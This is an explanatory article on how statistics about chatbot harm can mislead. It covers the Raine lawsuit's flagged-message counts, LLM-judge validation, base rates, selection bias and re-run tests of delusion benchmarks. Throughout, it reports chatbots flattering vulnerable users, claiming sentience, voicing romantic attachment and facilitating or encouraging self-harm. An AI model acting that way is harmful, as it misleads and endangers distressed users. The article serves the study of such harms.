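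In the *First Amended Complaint*, his daily use rises from under one hour in December to nearly four in March. *Chatbots under lens* reports a rise from one hour in January to five in March. If use rose four- or fivefold, flags per hour rose by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.5.

That estimate is shaky because the flags run to April but the recorded hours stop in March. If he spent even longer on ChatGPT in April, the rise per hour was smaller still.

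The lawyers' own total, however, suggests that "over 20" a week may considerably understate the figure for April. They count 377 flagged messages between September and 11 April. Even if every week up to the end of December had three, about 325 would remain for the following 14 or so weeks, an average of about 23 a week. The rate presumably didn't jump to that level at the start of January, so some later weeks must have been well above it. If the true figure for April was 40 a week, flags per hour would have risen by a factor of between about 2.7 and 5.

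A different set of figures from the same lawyers suggests that the subject did take up a growing share of what the two sides wrote. It appears in *Amended Complaint* (2025), a press sheet about the new filing:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share containing self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

These shares already adjust for volume, and they rose more than tenfold. Heavier use alone would have left them at 1.6%.

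The complaint calls this a "tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language", which sounds like an increase in the count. TIME reported it as an increase in the fraction, and the press sheet supports that reading. If "a few dozen" means 36, the count rose nearly ninetyfold, from about 0.6 chats a day in January to 51 a day in April, so the lawyers seem to have understated the increase.

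However, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the flags. At 200 chats a day, 11% is 22 a day, or nearly 700 in March alone, but OpenAI's software flagged only 377 messages in the whole transcript. The lawyers don't define "self-harm language" in either document, so it could be much broader than what the software flags, and it might include every reply that names a suicide hotline. Or the 200 and 300 could be from the busiest days instead of monthly averages, which would fit the allegation that he sent over 300 messages "in a single day".

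The evidence still suggests that heavier use doesn't explain the whole rise. A mistake in the number of chats per day would not by itself change the percentages, and a broad definition would raise January's share as well as April's. But nobody outside the case can tell whether the true rise was twofold or tenfold. A table listing each week's hours, and the number of messages and flagged messages from each side, would resolve most of this uncertainty without disclosing anything he wrote.

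### When adjusting for length misleads

A rate can also hide a serious harm in a long conversation. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 9,999 questions about homework and one about whether a plan to die would work, and the chatbot answers "Yes, that would be enough." The rate of harmful replies is 0.01%. If another student asks the same question after 99 homework questions and gets the same answer, the rate is 1%, but the first student was in no less danger. The Raines' son asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar and California's driving rules, and those exchanges would lower any rate computed over his whole transcript. Good chemistry answers don't offset a reply that encourages suicide, so for an event this rare and serious, the count and text of the harmful replies are more informative than a percentage.

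Ordinary questions can reverse a comparison. In this invented transcript, a user asks short homework questions in the autumn and gets long explanations. In the spring, the user is in distress and writes much more.

| Period | User's words | User's mentions | Chatbot's words | Chatbot's mentions | User's rate per 1,000 words | Chatbot's rate per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
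| Spring | 20,000 | 200 | 60,000 | 720 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Both | 25,000 | 201 | 160,000 | 760 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The chatbot mentions suicide at a higher rate than the user in both the autumn and the spring, but its rate over the whole transcript is about 40% lower than the user's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because most of the chatbot's words come from the autumn, when both rarely mentioned suicide, while most of the user's come from the spring. A defendant could therefore publish only the whole-transcript rates, or a plaintiff only the seasonal ones, without stating anything false.

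The spring row is the right one here because the dispute would be about how the chatbot behaved once the user was in distress. The same problem would arise with the word totals for the Raine transcript, if anyone obtains them. Long answers to short homework questions would raise the word ratio for the full seven months and make ChatGPT's rate look low. Calculating the ratio month by month, or only for conversations in which either side mentioned suicide, would avoid most of the problem. But selecting those conversations introduces another bias, because longer chatbot replies are more likely to mention suicide.

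Sometimes the total matters more than the rate. If reading about suicide night after night harms a vulnerable person, the harm may depend on how much that person reads. A boy who received 1,275 mentions of suicide received that many whether the rest of the conversation was long or short. Nobody has shown that harm rises with the number of mentions, and many of them may have been attempts to help. But an analyst who reports only a rate assumes that the total doesn't matter.

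Dividing by hours is also a problem in this case because the Raines allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations and that their son spent long hours on it as a result. If they are right, part of the harm came through the extra hours, and a rate per hour doesn't show that part. OpenAI could fairly use such a rate to argue that ChatGPT's replies didn't get worse from one hour to the next, but not to answer the charge that the product kept him there too long.

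### Clusters and peaks

The result may look more precise than it is, whichever denominator an analyst picks. A standard formula gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 5.2 to 6.9, but it treats each of the 1,275 and 213 mentions as an independent event. They aren't independent, because one bad night can produce a hundred mentions, and the user's mentions and the chatbot's tend to occur together.

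Suppose a chatbot mentions suicide 120 times in 200 conversations, and 60 of those mentions come from one conversation. The standard formula gives a total of 120, plus or minus 21, but without that one conversation the total would have been 60.

The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations. A program draws 200 conversations at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the statistic, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the big conversation is missing from about 37% of the samples and appears at least twice in about 26%, so the range is much wider. Each conversation has to stay whole, with both speakers' words in it, to preserve the connection between them. If a user returns to the same crisis in several threads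 over one night, the analyst should resample days instead.

No interval is necessary if the lawyers have the complete transcript and count correctly, because 1,275 is then the exact number of mentions. The uncertainty matters when someone generalizes from the count, for example by arguing that ChatGPT tends to mention suicide six times as often as a user in distress does. Even the wider interval is too narrow for a claim about users in general, because resampling one boy's conversations doesn't measure how much other people's would differ.

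Clustering also makes peak ratios unreliable, including the "up to 20 times" that *Chatbots under lens* gives for the boy's final weeks. The highest of several ratios can be large even when the underlying ratio hasn't changed. Suppose a user mentions suicide twice a day on average and a chatbot twelve times, with only random variation from day to day. Over 30 days, leaving out any day on which the user doesn't mention it, the highest daily ratio will typically be about 17 to one, although the underlying ratio is always six to one. That peak usually comes from a day on which the user mentioned suicide only once. Clustering would tend to push it higher.

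So a figure of "up to 20 times" could arise whether or not ChatGPT's behaviour changed in those weeks. The two totals for the full final weeks, with each side's word count, would be much better evidence than the peak.

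## Labelling messages with classifiers and language models

Word counts, even when corrected for length, don't distinguish a warning from encouragement. Researchers have to judge what each message does, and in a transcript of 100,000 messages they usually leave most of those judgements to a program. They first write a codebook that defines each behaviour, or code, they want to find. They label a sample of messages by hand and run a classifier or a model judge (a language model instructed to mark messages for a code) over the whole transcript. Then they choose the score at which a message counts as flagged and check the flags against human labels.

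Headlines normally give only the final percentage, and there is no standard test that it must have passed. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, Bunt, Goddard and colleagues write that this use of language models requires validation, but that it remains unclear exactly how psychologists should validate it.

### What the codebook decides

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in unusual detail in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They studied transcripts from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After reading samples, they drew up 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several revisions, with a psychiatrist on the team. Each code has a description and up to 12 examples of messages that do or don't fit it.

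The code for suicidal thoughts covers explicit statements of present or future intent, desire or plans. It excludes past intent, figures of speech and song lyrics. These exclusions remove many of the false matches that a keyword count would include, but they also leave messages such as "I was suicidal last month" out of the total.

The definition matters even more for sycophancy, which Moore and colleagues found in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Their category includes positive affirmation, even reassurance without praise, and summaries that show the chatbot has understood the user. "That sounds like a hard day, and it makes sense that you're tired" would qualify, though a good counselor might say the same. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbot put pleasing the user ahead of the truth.

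The March 2026 first version of the paper also gives the figure as "more than 80%" in its introduction. The project page for the conference version by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gives only "more than 70%", so that is the figure to cite. The page repeats another error, listing reflective summaries as the most common sycophantic code at 36.3%, although the first version's frequency table shows positive affirmation at 65%.

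### Nineteen transcripts and a model judge

Moore and colleagues recruited some participants through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They excluded transcripts that showed no evidence of delusions. The study can describe what happened in these cases but not how common such cases are.

The transcripts hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant supplied 121,415 of the messages and another only 125. To stop the longest transcripts from dominating, the researchers calculated each participant's rate and averaged the 19 rates. This choice greatly changes the results for some codes. On average, 9.1% of the chatbot's messages to a participant expressed romantic interest. Chatbots sent 45,086 such messages in total, or roughly 23% of their messages if they wrote about half of the 391,562.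 Both percentages are valid, but 9.1% better describes what a typical participant received.

ChatGPT's export stores edited messages and regenerated replies as branches of a tree. The researchers followed a single branch through each conversation, so their figures leave out the discarded versions.

For each message, the model judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, received the definition of a code and the three preceding messages. It had to give a reason, quote the words that supported its decision, and return a score from 0 to 10. The minimum score for flagging a message was 7 for most codes and 9 for those concerning harm and a few others.

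A judge given only three messages may lack the context to label them correctly. "I'm ready now" could be about an exam or a suicide, and the message that shows which may have come an hour earlier. Human labellers given the same three messages would have the same difficulty, so comparing their labels with the judge's doesn't reveal this kind of error.

Researchers sometimes reuse a validation after changing the judge. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests how newer chatbots respond to excerpts from these transcripts. It used the same instructions and cutoffs, but its judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which received all the preceding messages in each excerpt. The paper describes GPT-5.1's accuracy using the figures measured for Gemini. GPT-5.1 may well be better, but those figures aren't evidence of its accuracy.

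### Kappa and what it hides

To validate the judge, Moore and colleagues took 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. The judge had marked 10 of each 20 as positive, and the other 10 were random. Three of the researchers labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer, and the majority decided the final label.

| | People said yes | People said no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said yes | 183 | 116 |
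| Judge said no | 8 | 253 |

The judge and the majority agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judge said yes to 53.4% of the messages and people to 34.1%, so two labellers who answered at random with those frequencies would agree 48.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

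kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper reports a kappa of 0.566 between the judge and the human majority, and 0.613 among the human labellers, using a version for more than two people (Fleiss' kappa). Moore and colleagues call the two comparable. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority of three is more consistent than one person and so easier to agree with.

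A more serious problem is that kappa ignores the direction of errors. Two labellers with a kappa of 0.6 could produce nearly the same total if their false flags and misses roughly balanced. This judge made 116 false flags and missed only 8 messages, so its errors don't cancel out. Half the sample was chosen from messages the judge had flagged, which exaggerates the imbalance, but it also appears in the random half, where the judge flagged 49 of 280 messages and people flagged only 25.

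The averages also conceal large differences between codes:

| Code | Flagged test messages that people confirmed | Messages flagged in all 19 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies it is sentient | 13 of 14 | 50,613 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 8 of 12 | 27,677 |
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 7 of 10 | 475 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 4 of 13 | 75,450 |
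| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 3 of 10 | 106 |

The figure for claims of sentience looks reliable, but the code for facilitating self-harm, the most serious accusation in the table, is among the least reliable. Three of the ten flagged messages checked for this code were confirmed. That result is compatible with a true precision from about 7% to 65%, so between 7 and 69 of the 106 flagged messages may be real cases. This uncertainty also affects the paper's figures on how chatbots answered suicidal users.

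Moore and colleagues read every message that the judge had flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. Two of them confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the test sample, people had confirmed eight of ten flags for each code, so the sample greatly overstated how often the judge's violence flags were correct.

Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but doesn't find the messages that were missed, so 69 is best treated as a minimum. The 100% recall for suicidal thoughts in the test sample is almost meaningless, because ten random messages would hardly ever include a disclosure that appears a few dozen times in 391,562.

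Human labels contain mistakes too. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found a message in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of three people had said the message did not misrepresent the chatbot's abilities, but the researchers concluded that it probably did. They advise using the tool only to compute broad statistics or to pick out messages for people to read.

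### Thresholds and calibration

Of the 377 flagged messages in the Raine transcript, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. All three totals come from the same scores with different thresholds, and the largest is 16 times the smallest. A plaintiff could cite 377 and a defendant 23 without either stating anything false. The Raines' lawyers did better than most by publishing all three totals.

None of these totals is a count of messages that truly concern self-harm. A score of 90% means a nine-in-ten chance only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 messages with that score show the behaviour. Scores can be far from probabilities. Moore and colleagues' judge flagged suicidal thoughts, violent thoughts or the facilitation of self-harm only at scores of at least 9 out of 10, and people confirmed 85%, 62% and 30% of those flags respectively.

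To calibrate a classifier, an analyst labels messages from across the range of scores and fits a curve that converts each score into the observed share. A common choice is Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The analyst picks the values of a and b that best fit the human labels. The curve is right for messages like those in the sample, but may be badly wrong for others. Suppose half the messages in the sample are harmful and a certain score corresponds to a 90% chance of harm. In a transcript where only one message in 200 is harmful, the same score corresponds to about a 4% chance, even if harmful and harmless messages look the same as they did in the sample.

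In the Raine transcript, the error could be in the opposite direction. The boy often wrote about suicide in his last months, so many of the 196 flagged messages that scored 50% or less may have been real disclosures, though someone would have to read them to find out.

As with a word list, the best threshold depends on the use. A company choosing messages for a crisis team to read should set a low threshold. Anyone publishing a total as evidence of misconduct needs a high one or, better, a low one followed by human checking.

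### When the behaviour is rare

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 messages express suicidal thoughts, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 98% specificity (the share of other messages it correctly leaves unflagged).

| | Suicidal thoughts | No suicidal thoughts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
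| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flags are correct, a precision of 18%. Reporting the flagged share as the real rate would mean saying that 2.4% of messages express suicidal thoughts, nearly five times the true figure. Most flags are false because the classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages, and there are so many of them. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely improve precision, but raising specificity to 99.55% would bring it up to about 50%.

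Some published estimates concern much rarer behaviour. Raicu quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, fewer than one in 200 of this classifier's flags would be correct. If the 0.01% is simply the share of messages that OpenAI's software flagged, the software must wrongly flag no more than about one message in 10,000. Otherwise, OpenAI must have checked or corrected the flags, and readers would need to know how.

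An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can correct the observed share with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.5%. The formula gives the correct answer here because the error rates are known exactly. If the real specificity were 97.8%, the answer would be 0.27%, and at 97.5% it would be below zero. Estimating specificity to within 0.2 percentage points would require labelling about 19,000 harmless messages. For very rare behaviour, reading all the flagged messages is usually easier and gives a more trustworthy answer.

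Correcting for a judge's errors also requires error rates measured on the code in question. On the random messages in Moore and colleagues' test, the judge's sensitivity across all 28 codes was 76% and its specificity 88.2%. Applying these rates to their finding that 15.5% of user messages show delusional thinking gives a corrected share of about 6%. The sample is small, so the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to about 10%, but zero is implausible because the researchers selected these people for transcripts that showed delusions. The judge must be better on this code than on average, or worse at finding the delusional messages. The 15.5% may be too high, but the published data aren't enough to work out by how much.

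### The Brooks transcript

False alarms distort high percentages much less than low ones. In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of Allan Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT. He ran a set of classifiers over ChatGPT's messages. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness".

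OpenAI had developed the classifiers with researchers from MIT and released them publicly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 of them, each using a language model to look for a particular emotional cue. Phang, Lampe and colleagues expect some mistakes, and they offer the results as descriptive statistics, not as "a high-precision description of individual interactions". Adler's percentages summarize many messages, so they are closer to the intended use than a verdict on a single reply.

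If the classifier for agreement wrongly flagged 30% of the replies that didn't show it and missed none of those that did, correcting for the error would lower the share of agreeing replies only from 85% to 79%. The true share would be as low as half only if the classifier wrongly flagged 70% of the replies that didn't show agreement. So ordinary classifier error probably doesn't explain Adler's result.

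A loose definition of unwavering agreement could explain the 85% figure. Landymore doesn't explain what counts as unwavering agreement or how many messages Adler scored. If it includes any reply that carries out a request without objecting, 85% might be normal for a helpful chatbot, but confirming that would require a comparison with other people's transcripts. "Uniqueness" may be especially hard to judge. The closest code in Moore and colleagues' study is probably the one for grand significance, where people confirmed only 4 of 13 flags and agreed poorly with one another (kappa = 0.167).

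Adler also told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His analysis supports the claim that the company had suitable tools, but it doesn't show that anyone ran them on Brooks's messages at the time. OpenAI replied to Nolan that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. It didn't dispute Adler's percentages in that reply.

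### Four detectors and the same 6,237 replies

The choice of software can matter as much as the threshold. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it tells users that it needs them, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy. None of the eight concerns suicide, so a low flag rate wouldn't show that a chatbot is safe for a suicidal user.

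The researchers compared four systems. Two are classifiers, a linear model and a small neural network, that work from a numerical representation of each reply. The third is a model judge. The fourth, a "cascade", sends the judge only the replies that the linear model flags, and flags a reply only if the judge does too. The linear model's threshold in the cascade is low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases on the data used to set it, because the judge can remove false alarms but can't recover replies the linear model missed.

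Language models generated and labelled the 47,062 replies used for training. A single human annotator then checked 2,959 labels on 644 replies and agreed with 92.4% of them. With only one annotator, agreement between people could not be measured. About 70% of these replies were used to set thresholds and calibrate scores, and the rest were kept for the final test. The cascade did best on that test, with an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76. Those figures come from fewer than 200 replies, and some of the eight behaviours were rare among them.

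The researchers then ran all four systems on 6,237 replies from the people Moore and colleagues had studied. They also checked the flags by hand on a separate, much smaller set of replies from the same people.

| System | Replies flagged for at least one behaviour | Flags confirmed in the smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 37.8% | 65.6% |
| Neural network | 32.7% | 67.9% |
| Model judge | 21.5% | 88.4% |
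| Cascade | 14.9% | 96.6% |

A journalist could cite the same paper to report that these chatbots showed worrying behaviour in over a third of their replies, or in about a seventh. The systems that flag more replies are also less precise. Multiplying each system's flag rate by the share of its flags that were confirmed gives roughly 25%, 22%, 19% and 14%, so false alarms seem to explain a good part of the gap. This calculation is crude, because one reply can receive several flags and precision may be lower in the larger set. The rest of the gap presumably comes from true cases that the stricter systems miss.

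The cascade's 14.9% is probably the safest of the four figures to quote, as long as the writer names the system and says that it misses some cases. Akpinar and colleagues treat all four as descriptive, because nobody checked the flags in the larger set. They also warn against using the detections to judge specific users or conversations, which is how a lawyer with one client's transcript would want to use them.

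### Role-play

Role-play is hard for every system to label, because the same sentence can be a line in a story or a sincere statement. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. The model judge flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies for claiming a physical body. Stage directions between asterisks, such as "takes your hand", appeared in 77% of the flagged replies and 25% of the rest. The researchers had excluded role-play from their training data, so the trained classifiers had seen little of it and flagged less of it than the judge did. The judge may have taken the stage directions literally, or the classifiers may have missed real claims. Akpinar and colleagues say more human labelling is needed to settle the question.

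Whoever writes the codebook has to decide whether role-play counts, so better software alone wouldn't solve this problem. Moore and colleagues include role-play in their codes for romantic interest but exclude it from those for violence. Their romance figures may therefore include people who knew they were role-playing, and threats that users made in character but may have meant are missing from the violence figures.

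A user's understanding of what is fiction can also change over time. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. In such a transcript, a message may no longer be fiction even if its wording matches an earlier one that was, and a judge given only three earlier messages is unlikely to find where the change happened. Analysts can at least code role-play separately and publish each total with and without it, so that a company that dismisses an exchange as a story has to say which messages it means.

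## Choosing what to compare the figures with

Even if Steven Adler's classifiers made no mistakes, and more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks did show "unwavering agreement", readers would not know whether Brooks's conversation was unusual. If ChatGPT agreed just as steadily with people planning holidays, the 85% would be typical of the product, and the agreement alone couldn't explain why Brooks in particular came to believe in his formula. If the usual figure were 20%, his conversation would be very different from other people's. Finding out which is true requires running the same measure on other conversations.

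A high figure among ordinary users wouldn't clear the company either, because a chatbot that flatters everybody may hurt only the few people who are vulnerable to flattery. But that is a claim about the product's design, and it needs different evidence from a claim that the chatbot treated one person badly.

### Five possible comparisons

| Compare the transcript with | What it can show | What can mislead |
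|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' conversations | Whether the figure is unusual | They cover other topics, often with other models |
| The same user's earlier conversations | Whether something changed for this person | The person's life may have changed too |
| Similar users who came to no harm | Whether the behaviour goes together with harm | The users may differ in ways the transcripts don't show |
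| Another model's replies to the same messages | Whether a different chatbot would have answered differently | The user would have reacted differently to different answers |
| A trained person's replies to the same messages | Whether the chatbot fell short of good practice | No counselor chats for four hours every night |

The best comparison depends on the claim. A claim that ChatGPT gave worse replies than it should have requires a comparison with replies from another model or a trained person. A counselor would be especially useful for judging sycophancy, because coding the counselor's replies the same way would show how much of the chatbot's sycophancy total is ordinary good listening.

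Someone who argues that a behaviour contributes to harm needs to compare the harmed users with similar users who came to no harm. For the Raine case, the unharmed users would be teenagers who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in the same months and survived. Only OpenAI could find them, and it would have trouble, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, changed chatbots or died. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized data with independent researchers, including data on worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. They want these borderline cases for early warning signs, but the cases could also serve as a comparison group.

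### Starting from the people who came to harm

Almost every transcript in this field became available because somebody was hurt. Families search a phone after a death, and researchers advertise for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. It's a sensible way to find out what happened in the worst cases, but it makes some figures nearly impossible to interpret.

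For example, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68.1% of cases. To judge its safety from that figure, we would need to know its share of all chatbot use, which the reports alone can't show. If it also had 68% of use, the figure would be what we should expect from a product of average safety, and if it had 90%, it would look safer than its rivals.

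The same problem arises with behaviours. In this invented example, a million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them come to serious harm.

| | Came to harm | Came to no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot flattered the user | 90 | 599,910 | 600,000 |
| Chatbot didn't | 10 | 399,990 | 400,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

A study of the harmed users would correctly report that the chatbot had flattered 90% of them. But only 90 of the 600,000 flattered users were harmed, or about one in 6,700, so the 90% figure doesn't show that flattery usually leads to harm.

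Flattery may still matter here. The chatbot flattered 90% of the harmed users and 60% of the unharmed users, and the users it flattered were six times as likely to be harmed as those it didn't (0.015% against 0.0025%). If it had also flattered 90% of the unharmed users, flattered and unflattered users would have had the same risk of harm. The study of harmed users would have reported 90% in both cases.

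Researchers can make this comparison without a million transcripts. Epidemiologists often compare what people who fell ill were exposed to with what a similar number of people who didn't were exposed to. With 100 harmed and 100 unharmed users, the odds of having seen flattery would be 90 to 10 among the harmed and about 60 to 40 among the unharmed. Dividing 9 by 1.5 gives the same factor of six. The two methods agree because the harm is rare. The factor of six would still not prove that flattery caused the harm, since people in distress might both seek more reassurance and come to more harm.

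Heavy use can also make it misleading to count the users who saw a behaviour at least once. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience to all but one of their 19 participants. But the average participant received at least 9,000 replies, so even a chatbot that rarely made such claims would probably have made one to nearly everybody. Their finding that 21.2% of chatbot messages implied sentience is much more informative.

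Selection can also affect what the analyst counts. Moore and colleagues wrote their codes after reading samples of the transcripts, then chose among them partly by how common each behaviour was. This suits a study describing these 19 people, which is all they say their codes can do. But rare behaviours were less likely to make the list, so high percentages are partly a result of the method. Moore and colleagues also warn that several of the codes fit conversations without any delusion.

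Keyword counts have the same problem. A lawyer or reporter who knows how someone died will naturally count words connected with that death. An analyst who tries 200 words and publishes the one with the most lopsided ratio will find something striking in almost anyone's transcript. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the words before reading the transcript, or by choosing them from one half of the conversations and counting them in the other half.

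### Harmed users and ordinary users

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft ran the same detectors on both kinds of conversation. For their ordinary sample, they drew complete English conversations at random from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with two OpenAI models, and scored all 10,066 replies in them. The other sample is the 6,237 replies to Moore and colleagues' participants.

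| System | Share of replies flagged, harmed users | Share of replies flagged, WildChat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 37.8% | 3.2% | 12 |
| Neural network | 32.7% | 3.8% | 9 |
| Model judge | 21.5% | 0.4% | 54 |
| Cascade | 14.9% | 1.5% | 10 |

All four systems flagged far more replies to the harmed users. The size of the gap is much less certain, and one of the WildChat figures looks wrong. The cascade flags a reply only if both the linear model and the judge flag it, so it should never flag more than the judge alone. In WildChat, it apparently flagged nearly four times as many. The judge's answers vary somewhat between runs, but probably not by that much.

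Another result in the paper suggests that the 1.5% is the mistake. Akpinar and colleagues report that the cascade's rate in WildChat was no higher than 0.2% for any of the eight behaviours. Eight times 0.2% is 1.6%, so a total of 1.5% would require nearly all eight to reach that maximum and almost never occur in the same reply. A true figure of 0.4% or less would fit better, and the cascade's ratio would then be at least 37. Until someone corrects the paper, it is safer to leave out the ratio of ten for the cascade or to mention the problem beside it.

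The two samples also differ in ways unrelated to harm. WildChat's replies come from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, whereas most of the harmed users' replies came from GPT-4o, a later model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. WildChat's conversations are short, with an average of 2.3 replies in the full collection, and toxic material had been filtered out. People who know that researchers will keep their chats may also write less about their private lives. A better baseline would be long, personal conversations with GPT-4o from the same months.

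A more serious problem is that the sample from the harmed users doesn't represent their full transcripts. Its 6,237 replies come from excerpts that Moore and colleagues picked out for showing harmful behaviour.

### What happens when the same model answers again

Moore and colleagues picked those excerpts for *DelusionEval* (August 2026), their test of newer chatbots. It contains 589 different conversation histories from 18 people, and most histories are close to 20 messages long. For each user message, the newer chatbot receives the real conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes its own answer. A model judge scores that answer for a harmful or protective behaviour. The test then discards the answer and moves to the next user message, again using the original conversation.

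This design holds the user's words constant, which no comparison between groups of users can do. But it can't show how a conversation with the newer model would have developed, because a user who got a more sceptical answer early on might never have sent the later messages. The newer model also continues from another chatbot's replies, which may push it towards answers it wouldn't otherwise give.

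One of the models tested was GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. If the excerpts were typical, GPT-4o should have scored about the same the second time. It scored far lower:

| Type of behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

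How the researchers chose the excerpts probably explains much of this. They cut the transcripts into overlapping windows of 20 messages and, for each behaviour, generally kept the 10% of windows where it was most common. They used a lower threshold for rarer behaviours. A model then scored the windows for how clearly they showed the behaviour, and people reviewed the best candidates.

An invented example shows how much this can inflate a rate. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in half its replies, purely at random. Someone divides its replies into groups of ten and keeps the 10% of groups with the most flattery. About 77% of the replies in those groups will be flattering. If the chatbot answers the messages in those groups again, the rate will fall back to about 50%, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

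The original study offers a check, because it measured some of the same behaviours across the full transcripts.

| Behaviour | Full transcripts | Excerpts chosen for that behaviour | GPT-4o, run again on the excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or chat | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 30.3% | 14.7% |

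The two studies used different judges and averaged their results differently, so small gaps between their figures would mean little, but these gaps are large. Quoting 81.1% as the share of replies in which chatbots claimed sentience to deluded users would overstate the figure from the full transcripts nearly fourfold.

The excerpts also mix models. GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, an unknown model wrote 26%, and GPT-5 and others wrote the rest. But this mix can't explain the whole gap. If GPT-4o's original replies had been sycophantic at the re-run rate of 35.5%, the other 36% of replies would have needed a rate of about 110% to bring the average up to 62.2%.

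Moore and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. In their results, they say it is expected because they had selected harmful conversations. In their discussion, they suggest that the real ChatGPT had things the test lacked, such as hidden instructions, memory of other conversations and different versions of GPT-4o. Selection would make the original figures too high as a guide to GPT-4o's behaviour, whereas missing memory and instructions would mean that the test understates how real chatbots behave. Running GPT-4o on randomly chosen excerpts would help separate the two explanations, because any gap that remained couldn't come from selection.

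The re-run also changes how much newer models seem to have improved. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, 70.6 percentage points below the original chatbots, but about half of that drop also appears when GPT-4o answers again. The fair comparison is between the two models under the same test, where GPT-5.4 is 34.7 points lower than GPT-4o, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 42. That is still a big improvement, and a company could cite it without counting the other 36 points, which come from the way researchers picked the excerpts.

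### Audit rates depend on the questions

Advocacy groups pose as users so that they don't have to wait for real users to be harmed. In the best-known example, *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses (53%) as harmful. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 66% for eating disorders and 50% for substance abuse.

The group's researchers wrote 60 prompts, 20 on each subject, and sent each one 20 times. They meant the prompts to reflect the interests of vulnerable teenagers, and many prompts ask directly for dangerous information. Researchers marked a response as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", and a second researcher checked the marks. This standard is broad enough that a response could meet it even if it came with a warning.

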